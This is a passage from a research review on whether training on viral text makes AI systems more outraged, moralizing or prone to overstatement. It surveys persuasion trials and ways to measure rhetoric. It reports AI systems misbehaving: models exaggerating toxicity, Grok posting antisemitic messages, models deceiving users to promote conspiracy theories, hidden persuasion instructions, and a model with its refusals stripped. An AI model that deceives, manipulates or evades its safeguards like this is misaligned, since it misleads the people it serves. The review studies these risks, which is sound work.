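A model can also pick up an outraged style from posts in its prompt, without further training. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to reply to political tweets while impersonating 1,186 real users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. One version of the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, and the other gave the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets.

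Google's Perspective API rated about 5% of the users' real replies as toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when given only the person's politics. Toxicity rose when they were given the tweets, and two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, then exceeded the human rate.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 tweets in the prompt. If a model imitated the tweets perfectly, its replies would rank in the middle on average, and about one in 31 would be more toxic than all 30 tweets. Most of the models' replies ranked in the upper half, and the Google models' replies were often at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt.

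The models exaggerated other traits as well. About 4% of real tweets had a hashtag and 13% had an emoji, but each appeared in more than 49% of Mistral's replies. Some partisan hashtags, such as #MAGA, appeared 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in people's. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% after it was given their tweets.

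The researchers attribute this to training, which they say gives extra weight to striking political words. But the next-token loss doesn't do this, since a model that used #MAGA ten times as often as the people in its training data would have a higher loss than one that matched them. The prompt is a more likely cause. The researchers told the models that the tweets demonstrated the user's personality and asked for a reply in character, which encourages caricature. Post-training may also contribute, since all six models had been through it. Testing their base versions the same way would help identify the cause.

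#### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Its developer, then called xAI, apologized a few days later and blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. The company said the update added instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was replying to, to be engaging and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. It said these instructions made Grok echo X users' posts, including extremist ones.

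This account fits the experiment by Nudo and colleagues, in which models that saw a user's posts often wrote something worse. If the account is accurate, the prompt was the immediate cause, because the model itself had not changed, but the training data may still have contributed. SpacexAI has disclosed that it trained Grok 4.5, a later model, on posts from X. If Grok's training in 2025 also included such posts, it may have been more likely than other models to imitate extremists under the same instructions.

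Testing this would require giving the same instructions and posts to two models that differed only in whether they were trained on posts from X. Nobody outside the company has such a pair. The episode is therefore good evidence that instructions to be engaging can bring out hateful writing, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the effects of training on viral posts.

#### A social network of models

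In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a site resembling X on which every user is a language model. They collected 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024, so the models are old. The agents chose what to post, like and reply to, and had a memory of their earlier activity.

Of these agents, 31% wrote at least one toxic post. They averaged more than 200 posts each, so if every post were equally likely to be toxic, a rate of only about one in 600 would produce this figure. The true rate is probably higher because some agents wrote more than one toxic post. Toxic posts expressed more anger and disgust than others, and many were about humans, with hashtags such as #KillAllHumans.

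Toxic posts were not reliably more popular. Among agents that had written something toxic, 80% got slightly more views, likes and comments on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. If someone trained a model on the most popular posts from this site, a small group of agents could supply much of the hostility in the training data.

Over time, the agents' posts became less like their initial character descriptions and more like the posts of the agents they were connected to. Their context therefore seems to have affected their style, although Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive, not causal. The character descriptions may also have caused some of the hostility, since an agent introduced as a villain will probably write like one. The hostility also depended on the prompt. In a test on 500 agents with a history of toxic posts, those told to consider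 the harm first were 43% less willing to share such a post again.

### Base models and finished assistants

The best available way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. If only the assistant moralizes, post-training is responsible. If both do, pretraining probably contributed. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a comparison for outrage or moralizing, but some exist for related behavior.

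Post-training can reduce one unwanted behavior while increasing another. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that it made models less toxic, but Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models were more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected.

The most relevant comparison for overstatement is OpenAI's 2023 test of how well GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After post-training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Peters and Chin-Yee cite other studies in which training on human ratings led models to express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. These findings suggest that post-training is a more likely cause of overconfidence than viral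 text, although assigning a probability to a multiple-choice answer is very different from making a sweeping claim in prose.

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model but gave them different post-training. In the fairness game, V3's ratings after unfair splits were 19 points more negative than people's, and R1's were 48 points more negative. R1's ratings also correlated more strongly with its punishments (−0.62, against −0.44 for V3). Because both models had the same pretraining, these differences must come from post-training, either directly or through the reasoning that post-training taught R1 to write out before it answers.

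Base models are difficult to test fairly. A researcher has to present each question as part of a document, such as a forum thread or an interview, and the type of document suggests who is speaking. The same base model may sound angry in a forum thread and calm in an encyclopedia article. Using the same format for the assistant makes the comparison fairer, but the assistant may then behave differently than it does in an ordinary chat.

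Even a well-controlled comparison would show only which stage of training produced the tone, not which text. A base model that writes indignantly could have learned to do so from viral posts, newspaper columns or sermons. To isolate the effect of viral text, researchers would need base models whose training data differed only in the amount of viral text, like the models Li and colleagues trained with different amounts of text from 4chan.

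## Persuasion trials with human participants

Even if training on viral text made an assistant more indignant, the indignation might not change anyone's mind. As of December 2026, no one appears to have tested this by randomly assigning people to models trained with and without viral text. Worries about such training tend to assume that rhetoric that spreads also persuades. Existing trials can test that assumption, because researchers have varied how models argue and measured the effect on people's opinions.

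### Facts and moral appeals

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, usually discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

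For each conversation, chance decided which of eight prompts the model received. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each added a strategy:

- presenting many facts and pieces of evidence
- telling stories
- pointing out that other people agree
- drawing out the user's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- fitting the case to the user's moral values ("moral reframing")
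- using techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.

The eighth prompt described all six and let the model choose. Because the assignment was random, differences in persuasion between the prompts come from the prompts and not from the people or issues involved.

The information prompt moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, which was 2.29 more than the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

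Moral reframing is very different from outrage. A model using it might defend wind farms to a patriotic user as a way to make the country self-sufficient, without blaming anyone or sounding angry. The poor result for moral reframing is evidence against the idea that moral appeals are especially persuasive. However, the experiments did not test outrage, because none of the eight prompts told a model to condemn people.

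Prompts that produced more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy prompts could explain part of this relationship. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

Facts seem to be less useful for attracting attention. In the study of Brazilian YouTube videos, logical appeals were associated with less engagement and moral appeals with slightly more likes. The two studies are too different to compare strictly, but together they suggest that popular text is a poor source of arguments that change minds.

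### Persuasion and accuracy

Methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations on a scale of 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the prompt asked for information.

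| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Other changes to the models or their instructions followed a similar pattern, with one exception. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
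|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information | −0.73* | −2.51 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. Yet they differ in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. An assistant's persuasiveness may therefore depend more on its post-training than on what it learned in pretraining.

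The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. They produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. That is about three times as many accurate claims as average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

An inaccurate claim could be an honest error, an overstatement or a deception, and a score out of 100 doesn't distinguish between them. Changing "may reduce crime" to "halves crime" overstates the evidence, while getting the date of a law wrong is just an error. Error is the simplest explanation for much of the inaccuracy, because the information prompt specified high-quality facts. A model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation will probably run out of those it can state reliably and start guessing. Overstatement probably contributes too, since arguing for one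 side favors the strongest version of each claim.

Deception is the least likely explanation for the gain in persuasion. The model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, though they still leave readers with false beliefs.

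### Promoting conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. In most of the experiments, the models had explicit permission to deceive.

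When allowed to lie, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for them and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against them. On average, arguing against the theories was not significantly more effective than arguing for them. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

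In another experiment, the prompt required GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and their persuasive effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. GPT-4o could evidently avoid many of its falsehoods when told to, so ignorance did not explain all of them, at least in this setting.

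Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the conspiracy theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can use true statements to support a conclusion far stronger than the evidence allows, by leaving out context or placing unrelated facts side by side. A test for overstatement therefore has to examine whole arguments as well as individual sentences.

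Newer models given permission to invent evidence differed greatly.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Clearly false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, which again suggests that false claims are not what persuades people. Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief in the conspiracy below its original level.

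### Training for persuasive effect

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This is a close equivalent of training on viral text. The training raised the share of accurate claims but added only 0.26 points of persuasion. The p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7 points, so a large gain is unlikely.

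Their other method worked much better on the open models. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and this reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points on the open models but by an average of only 0.63 on commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much.

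Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, seem to have found the opposite. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with most of its refusals removed and fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites so that it would comply with requests to persuade. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and after that used preference optimization on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. Fine-tuning on arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, and preference optimization added only another 0.03.

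Both studies used human readers, so the difference between their results can't be due to one using an automated judge. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the opinions of 835 Americans before and after they read texts on ten political issues. Their study used a language model as a judge only during development, to check whether candidate models wrote coherently.

The models' different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement about imitation. The conspiracy-trained model had learned to continue web pages, so it had a lot to gain from seeing well-formed arguments. The open models in the *Levers* study had already trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations and had instructions to persuade. They imitated conversations from similar models, which may have taught them little new.

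The successful and unsuccessful uses of preferences also involved different methods. The reward model chose among fresh replies during each conversation and left the persuading model unchanged. Preference optimization changed the model itself, but its pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so it added little new information. Dalmiere and colleagues also used a learning rate at least ten times lower than any they tried for fine-tuning on arguments, which may have left the model almost unchanged. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of preference optimization runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, which doesn't rule out a useful effect.

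Another complication is that Dalmiere and colleagues measured opinion change by subtracting each person's first rating from the second and averaging over the ten issues. If a model argued for some proposals and against others, its effects would partly cancel. This might explain why GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even though static messages by GPT-4o in the *Levers* study moved opinions by about 7 points. It might also exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning on arguments. The arguments came from the collection that Chang and colleagues used, and in their experiment training on it made a model more inclined to argue for whatever claim it was given.

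Neither study selected its training text by popularity. The *Levers* result is more relevant to modern assistants because they can already argue competently. It suggests that copying successful messages would add little to how persuasive they are.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved participants' political opinions, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, and how much further the models moved them.

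| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

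The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of factual claims fell from about 37 to 12, and the effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim lost. That is less than the 0.30 in the earlier experiments, as we would expect if each extra claim adds less than the one before. But the limit also changed length and speed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of claims.

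Accuracy again mattered little to participants. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Readers who can't detect overstatement won't penalize a model for it, and their approval could reward it.

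### Confident wording

A model can also overstate by sounding too certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or paid human persuaders try to steer people toward right or wrong answers in a quiz. When arguing for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4%. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall lead of 7.6 percentage points.

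This is suggestive evidence that overstatement persuades, but the researchers didn't vary the wording experimentally. DeepSeek V3 used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. In the trials against experts, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive. The tasks may explain the difference. A quiz question with two possible answers gives persuaders less opportunity to present evidence than a long political conversation does, so confidence may matter more.

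Arguing confidently for a wrong answer can also make people less likely to follow a model's later advice. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. After people recognized that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. A habit of exaggeration might therefore make an assistant less persuasive over time, at least where users can notice its mistakes.

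### Emotional intensity

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, come closer to testing the effect of outrage. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the arguments to make them more or less emotional while keeping their content. People judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, and the researchers checked whether changing the emotion changed their choice.

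The verdict stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. In arguments from political debates, emotion helped about 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. In a collection of German arguments about subjects such as health and law, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. People's judgements can also vary randomly, which would raise both the "helped" and "hurt" figures, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone.

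The experiment measured how strong the emotion was and did not separate anger from fear, sympathy or joy. Chen and Eger cite earlier work by Greschner and Klinger in which joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. The participants also did not report their opinions before and after reading, and someone can find an argument convincing without changing their mind. The results suggest that making a political argument more emotional could make it slightly more convincing, but they give no reason to expect outrage to have a large persuasive effect.

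### Getting people to act or share

Outrage might be better at getting people to act than at changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 people in the UK to support causes such as nuclear disarmament, and recorded whether they signed a real petition. In the second of two experiments, conversations with the models raised the signing rate by an average of 19.7 percentage points.

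The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. One strategy tried to arouse emotion, though not specifically outrage. Its gain was between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it was at least as good as information at getting people to sign.

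Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was only 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could still be moderate. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition but increased signing mainly among those who already did, which is better evidence that the two processes differ. If people share moral-emotional posts partly to affirm their membership of a group, such posts might also mobilize supporters without converting anyone. But in the petition study described earlier, outraged posts spread widely without bringing more signatures, which is a reason not to assume this.

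The messages that persuade people are also not always the ones they share. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, it raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Arguing against the theories cut that share by 23.9 points across the four models. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

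### From trials to ordinary use

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a model instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 American voters access to it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

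The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The corresponding shifts in support for a payment of $1,500 a month were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The effect was small partly because the assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about economics. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much weaker than a long conversation full of evidence. Velez and colleagues also found that users of the persuasive assistant were more likely to think it biased and less willing to keep using it.

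Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He reports an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

In the trials against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

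A model with an indignant default style could express indignation about any subject that invited it, so users might encounter the style far more often than participants in the eight-week experiment encountered the assistant's arguments about basic income. But its indignation would have no single target and might push opinions in different directions on different days. It would more likely affect how users argue and judge, for example by making them quicker to blame people. None of these trials tested for that, since they mainly measured opinions on particular questions and actions such as signing or donating.

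## Methods for measuring a shift in rhetoric

To detect a shift in rhetoric, researchers need a method for scoring texts and an estimate of how often the scores are wrong. Most existing methods come from research on social media posts. An assistant's replies are longer, more polite and less often outraged than those posts, so even if a method works on tweets, researchers should test it on assistant replies before relying on it.

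### Outrage

The simplest method is to count the words in a text that appear on a word list, and report a total or a rate per thousand words. For *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, four trained research assistants checked the lists from Brady and colleagues' 2017 study. They rated the moral and moral-emotional words as more moral than other words, with fairly good agreement (a Kendall's W of 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement). But they rated single words, and most errors come from context. A count would include "shame" in "There is no shame in asking for help," which expresses no outrage, and could miss the accusation in "They knew about the brakes and sold her the car anyway."

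More sophisticated methods are only slightly more accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared several with human judgements of whether tweets had moral content. The best word list agreed with people on 70% of tweets, a small OpenAI model on 72%, and Mformer, a classifier trained for the task, on 76%. But methods with nearly the same accuracy can lead to different conclusions. In tweets about gun control, moral content predicted no extra retweets when the researchers used a word list (a ratio of 0.98) and 3.73 times as many when they used the OpenAI model, though the two ratios may be on different scales.

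The Digital Outrage Classifier, which Brady and colleagues built for their 2021 study, labels a tweet as expressing moral outrage or not. It is a neural network trained on 26,000 labeled tweets about five public controversies. For the largest controversy, the hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, five liberals and five conservatives labeled every tweet. The classifier's output matched the human labels 75% of the time.

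The researchers also compared the classifier with eight experts, who labeled 500 tweets with a group reliability of 0.88 (1 is perfect). Replacing one expert with the classifier gave 0.87. This figure overstates how well the classifier agrees with the experts, because the other seven experts keep it high. By a rough calculation, replacing one expert with someone who labeled at random would still give about 0.82.

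Brady and colleagues warn that the classifier may work less well on other platforms and topics, and that it is probably better at tracking changes than at estimating a single level. This makes it suitable for comparing two models, as long as it makes the same errors on both.

Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, built a detector for ragebait, posts intended to make readers angry, on Japanese X. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labeled the training posts, and three smaller language models trained on those labels voted on whether each new post was ragebait. On a test set that was half ragebait, the vote matched GPT's labels 84% of the time. Two people who labeled 200 of the posts agreed with each other on 78.5% of them, and each agreed with GPT on about 75%.

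An assistant that had become more indignant might score no higher on a ragebait detector, because ragebait and outrage only partly overlap. One of the paper's examples of ragebait is a sneer that people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing, which could provoke readers but doesn't express much outrage. One of its examples of ordinary posts complains that a politician's punishment was "far too lenient", which is closer to outrage as defined here.

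Neither classifier identifies who the text blames. *Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds the people and topics in a text and scores the writer's attitude to each on three scales: opposed or defended, harmful or helpful, and harmed or helped by others. Given "How can they do this to the children??", it scores "they" as opposed and harmful, and "children" as defended and harmed. An ordinary sentiment classifier would label the whole sentence negative. These scores could help separate outrage from grief.

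All these instruments depend on human judgement at some point, and people tend to overestimate outrage. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks*, found that readers inferred more intense outrage from posts than the people who wrote them reported feeling. The bias was stronger in readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. A language model has no reported feeling to check against, so human labels of its replies measure only how outraged the replies seem to readers. Having both heavy and light users of social media label the same replies would show how much the labels vary with social media use.

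### Moralizing

Many classifiers of moral language draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They identify which categories a text invokes, or just whether it contains moral language, which is much easier. When Cheng and colleagues asked for the category as well, the best instrument, a word list, was right 55% of the time and the OpenAI model 46%.

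*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) includes a classifier that labels Reddit posts as moralized or not. In a test set of 2,682 posts, people had labeled about half as moralized. The classifier flagged 79% of that half, and 73% of all the posts it flagged were ones people had labeled as moralized. However, a post labeled as moralized may discuss right and wrong without lecturing anyone.

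*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a passage is moralizing only if it invokes a moral value, makes a demand (openly or by implication) and uses the value to support the demand. A passage that attacks a mayor for ignoring child poverty and calls for politicians to be held accountable meets this definition, but a description of how researchers collected data on child poverty does not. Two annotators applied the definition to German texts from seven genres, including parliamentary debates and letters to newspapers, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

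Language models labeled text as moralizing much more often than people did. In a set of 150 passages, five models labeled 59% as moralizing on average, compared with 38% for three experts and 23% to 24% for two students with only a few months' experience. Many of the passages the models mislabeled as moralizing used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" neutrally. The models also missed demands that the writer only implied. Detailed instructions improved their accuracy slightly, but adding examples did not reliably help. The students' lower figures suggest that ordinary users may have a narrower idea of moralizing than specialists do.

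These instruments do not take the user's question into account, so they cannot detect whether the user asked for a moral judgement. Human coders therefore need to see the question and the reply together. They can record whether the question invites a moral judgement, whether the reply gives one, and whether the reply tells the user how to behave. A reply moralizes if it gives a moral judgement or tells the user how to behave when the question did not invite a moral judgement. The coders should not know which model wrote each reply, and at least two should label each one, since disagreements are likely to be common. Requests for advice are especially hard to label, because some people would consider a brief ethical warning part of good advice.

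### Overstatement

Overstatement is the easiest of these outcomes to define precisely when a source is available. The measure compares a claim with its source and identifies each way the claim goes further. Suppose a study of 200 nurses in one hospital found that those who napped during night shifts made slightly fewer errors, and a model summarizes this as "Napping prevents medical errors". The summary extends the result from these nurses to everyone, turns an association into a cause, and implies a large effect where the study found a small one. Scoring scope, causal strength, effect size and certainty separately would show which kind of overstatement training had increased.

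The wording changes that Peters and Chin-Yee look for are easy to count but can be harmless, while the smoothing score of Singha Roy and colleagues depends partly on how well their models search for evidence. Researchers could test either method by writing a faithful summary and an inflated summary of each source, then counting how often the method scores the inflated one higher.

Both methods measure faithfulness to a source, not truth, so a model that accurately summarizes an exaggerated press release gets a good score. For questions without a source, researchers have to gather the best available evidence themselves, and the result depends on which evidence they choose.

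### Manipulative rhetoric

For a 2020 contest in SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, annotators read news articles and marked phrases that used any of 14 propaganda techniques, including loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear, and exaggeration or minimization. A classifier trained on such annotations identifies phrases in an article that are likely to use one of these techniques and labels each with the technique's name. Researchers validate the classifier by comparing the phrases it identifies with those the annotators marked.

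A rhetorical technique can suggest manipulation but doesn't prove it. For example, "this brutal attack" is loaded language, but it may be an accurate description. The classifier might also miss a calm paragraph that contains an invented statistic. Because it is trained on news articles, it may misread the encouragement and direct advice common in an assistant's replies.

Judge models are more flexible. A researcher gives one a definition, the conversation and any relevant sources, and it returns a label or a score. It can check whether a statistic appears in the source, or whether a reply hides an important drawback. It can't observe an intention to deceive, so the definition should refer to features of the text, such as a false claim that supports the recommended choice. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, described earlier, uses a judge model to assess a separate question, whether a model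 tries to persuade at all.

Judges can be wrong in the same direction every time, as the models were on moralizing passages. Running the same judge more times makes its score more stable but doesn't remove this error.

### Correcting for classifier error

When outrage is rare, most of the replies a classifier flags may be false alarms. Suppose that a classifier flags 80% of outraged replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of other replies (its specificity). If the true outrage rate is θ, the share it flags is

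p = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

With a true rate of 2%, the classifier flags 1.6% of all replies correctly and 4.9% wrongly, for a total of 6.5%. With a true rate of 3%, the total is 7.25%. Outrage has risen by half, but the observed rate has risen by less than an eighth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving for the true rate with a formula from epidemiology:

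θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.02, the correct rate.

The formula removes the bias only if researchers know the two error rates, which they have to estimate from replies that people have labeled. Suppose they run the classifier on 10,000 replies and estimate its error rates from 500 outraged replies and 500 calm ones. By Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, the corrected rate is 2% plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points, which is far too imprecise to tell 2% from 3%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so labeling more calm replies helps, but even with 950 calm replies and 50 outraged ones, the margin is about 1.9 points.

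Having people label 1,000 randomly chosen replies would give a margin of error of about 0.9 points. When outrage is rare, human labels can therefore be more useful as direct measurements than as a way to correct a classifier. Lee and colleagues also work out when each approach is more precise. An automatic classifier helps more when it makes few errors or when the behavior is common.

#### Comparing two models

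Comparing two models is easier if the classifier has the same error rates on both. The difference between their true rates is then the observed difference divided by 0.75, and errors in estimating the specificity mostly cancel out.

But training on viral text might change a model's style in ways that make the classifier less accurate. Suppose the trained model expresses outrage no more often than before but writes more bluntly, which lowers the classifier's specificity on its replies from 95% to 94%. The classifier would then flag 7.48% of them. If the researchers still used 95% in the formula, they would wrongly report that outrage had risen from 2% to 3.3%.

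*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this problem. Two judge models graded two other models' answers to questions whose correct answers were known. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler's judges graded correctness, but a judge of tone could also do better on one model's replies than on another's.

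The remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's replies. Prediction-powered inference then uses the classifier to adjust the rate they found. Suppose people find outrage in 2% of 1,000 replies, and the classifier flags 6.8% of those replies but only 6.5% of all 10,000. The sample apparently contained slightly too many replies of the kind the classifier flags, so the simplest version of the method lowers the estimate by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.7%. In Fiedler's simulations, the method was much more reliable than sharing the classifier's error rates between models.

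#### Error rates of real classifiers

We calculated the following error rates from the published results of three classifiers. For the Digital Outrage Classifier, we assumed that the published F1 score of 0.71, which combines misses and false alarms, measures how well it detects outraged tweets.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged if the true rate were 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
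| Digital Outrage Classifier | 70% | 79% | 22% |
| Ragebait detector | 86% | 82% | 19% |
| Reddit moralization classifier | 79% | 72% | 29% |

None comes close to the 95% specificity in the example. But these figures come from tests in which roughly half the texts were positive, and they may not apply elsewhere. When Qi and colleagues ran the ragebait detector on 17.4 million posts from X, it flagged only 6.4%. With a specificity of 82%, it should have flagged about 18% even if none were ragebait, so the correction formula gives an impossible rate of −17%.

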